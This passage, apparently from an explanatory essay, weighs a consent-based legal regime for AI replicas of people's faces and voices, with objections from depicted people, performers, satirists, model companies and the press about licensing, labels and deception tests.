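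This arrangement would allow voluntary licences like Grimes's but not compulsory ones. The fan with the cloned love song could use only the voices of singers who had agreed to take part, even if he wanted someone else's.

The arrangement has drawbacks. A small film company that cannot afford a star could not afford the star's replica either. Requiring consent would not protect actors' jobs in general, since a studio could generate a performer who resembles nobody. Rothman accepts that result and compares it to the work actors lost to reality television and sports broadcasts. The upload check would block some legitimate work, such as a satirical video of a village mayor whom no general model can depict. Most importantly, it would do little about anonymous people who run downloaded models on their own computers and post the results on sites that ignore complaints.

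### Objections from each side

The people depicted would object that a label does not give them back control. Stampe described seeing her selfie turned into a video in which she appeared to speak. She allowed that a satire page might have posted it, or that it might have said "satire" at the end, but she still found it a violation to see her face and body manipulated. A rule that allows labelled commentary would leave many public figures feeling as she did. Requiring consent instead would let politicians block realistic jokes about themselves, and they would probably block mostly those made by their critics.

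Some subjects would also object to the ban on selling. Mundy-Jackson notes that James's lifetime contract with Nike is worth about $1 billion, almost twice what he has earned from playing basketball. That deal does not depend on a replica, but it shows how much a company will pay for certainty. A retiring actor might reasonably want a single large payment for a replica she no longer cares about, and a limit on licence length would reduce the price. The law would override her judgement partly to protect beginners with less bargaining power, and she could fairly call that paternalistic.

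Creators have good reason to fear a rule based on deception. Some satire works because the audience believes it for a few seconds, and a video that is plainly absurd by the end may look real in a ten-second excerpt. Judges could reduce this risk by asking what a reasonable viewer would believe after watching the whole work, and by holding the person who cut the excerpt responsible for it. Some comedians would still soften their jokes to avoid a lawsuit. Film-makers could also complain that the rule restricts software but not human lookalikes.

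Much of the new harm to private people comes from pupils, former partners and other casual users who take the easiest route, so a consent check that stops them is useful even if a skilled stalker can avoid it. The burden would fall on law-abiding companies, because publishers of downloadable models cannot check anything and the makers of "nudify" tools would not try. Those companies would have to collect identity documents and recordings of faces or voices from people who may never have used the service, and storing these would attract thieves. They could limit that risk by deleting the recordings once they had confirmed consent.

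The press would object that a test based on deception is more expensive to litigate than a list of exclusions. A judge can often tell from an article that it is news, but deciding whether an audience was misled may take surveys, expert witnesses and months of questions about editing. If labelling were the only cheap way to avoid that litigation, labels would become compulsory in practice, and Judge Mendez thought a forced label could ruin a joke. The law should therefore keep the Senate bill's exclusions as well. A newsroom reporting on a fake could then rely on the list, and a documentary team reconstructing a meeting could choose to add a caption. A broadcaster that did not label the mayor's cloned voice would still be taking a risk, but newsrooms rarely have a good reason to hide that software generated a voice.
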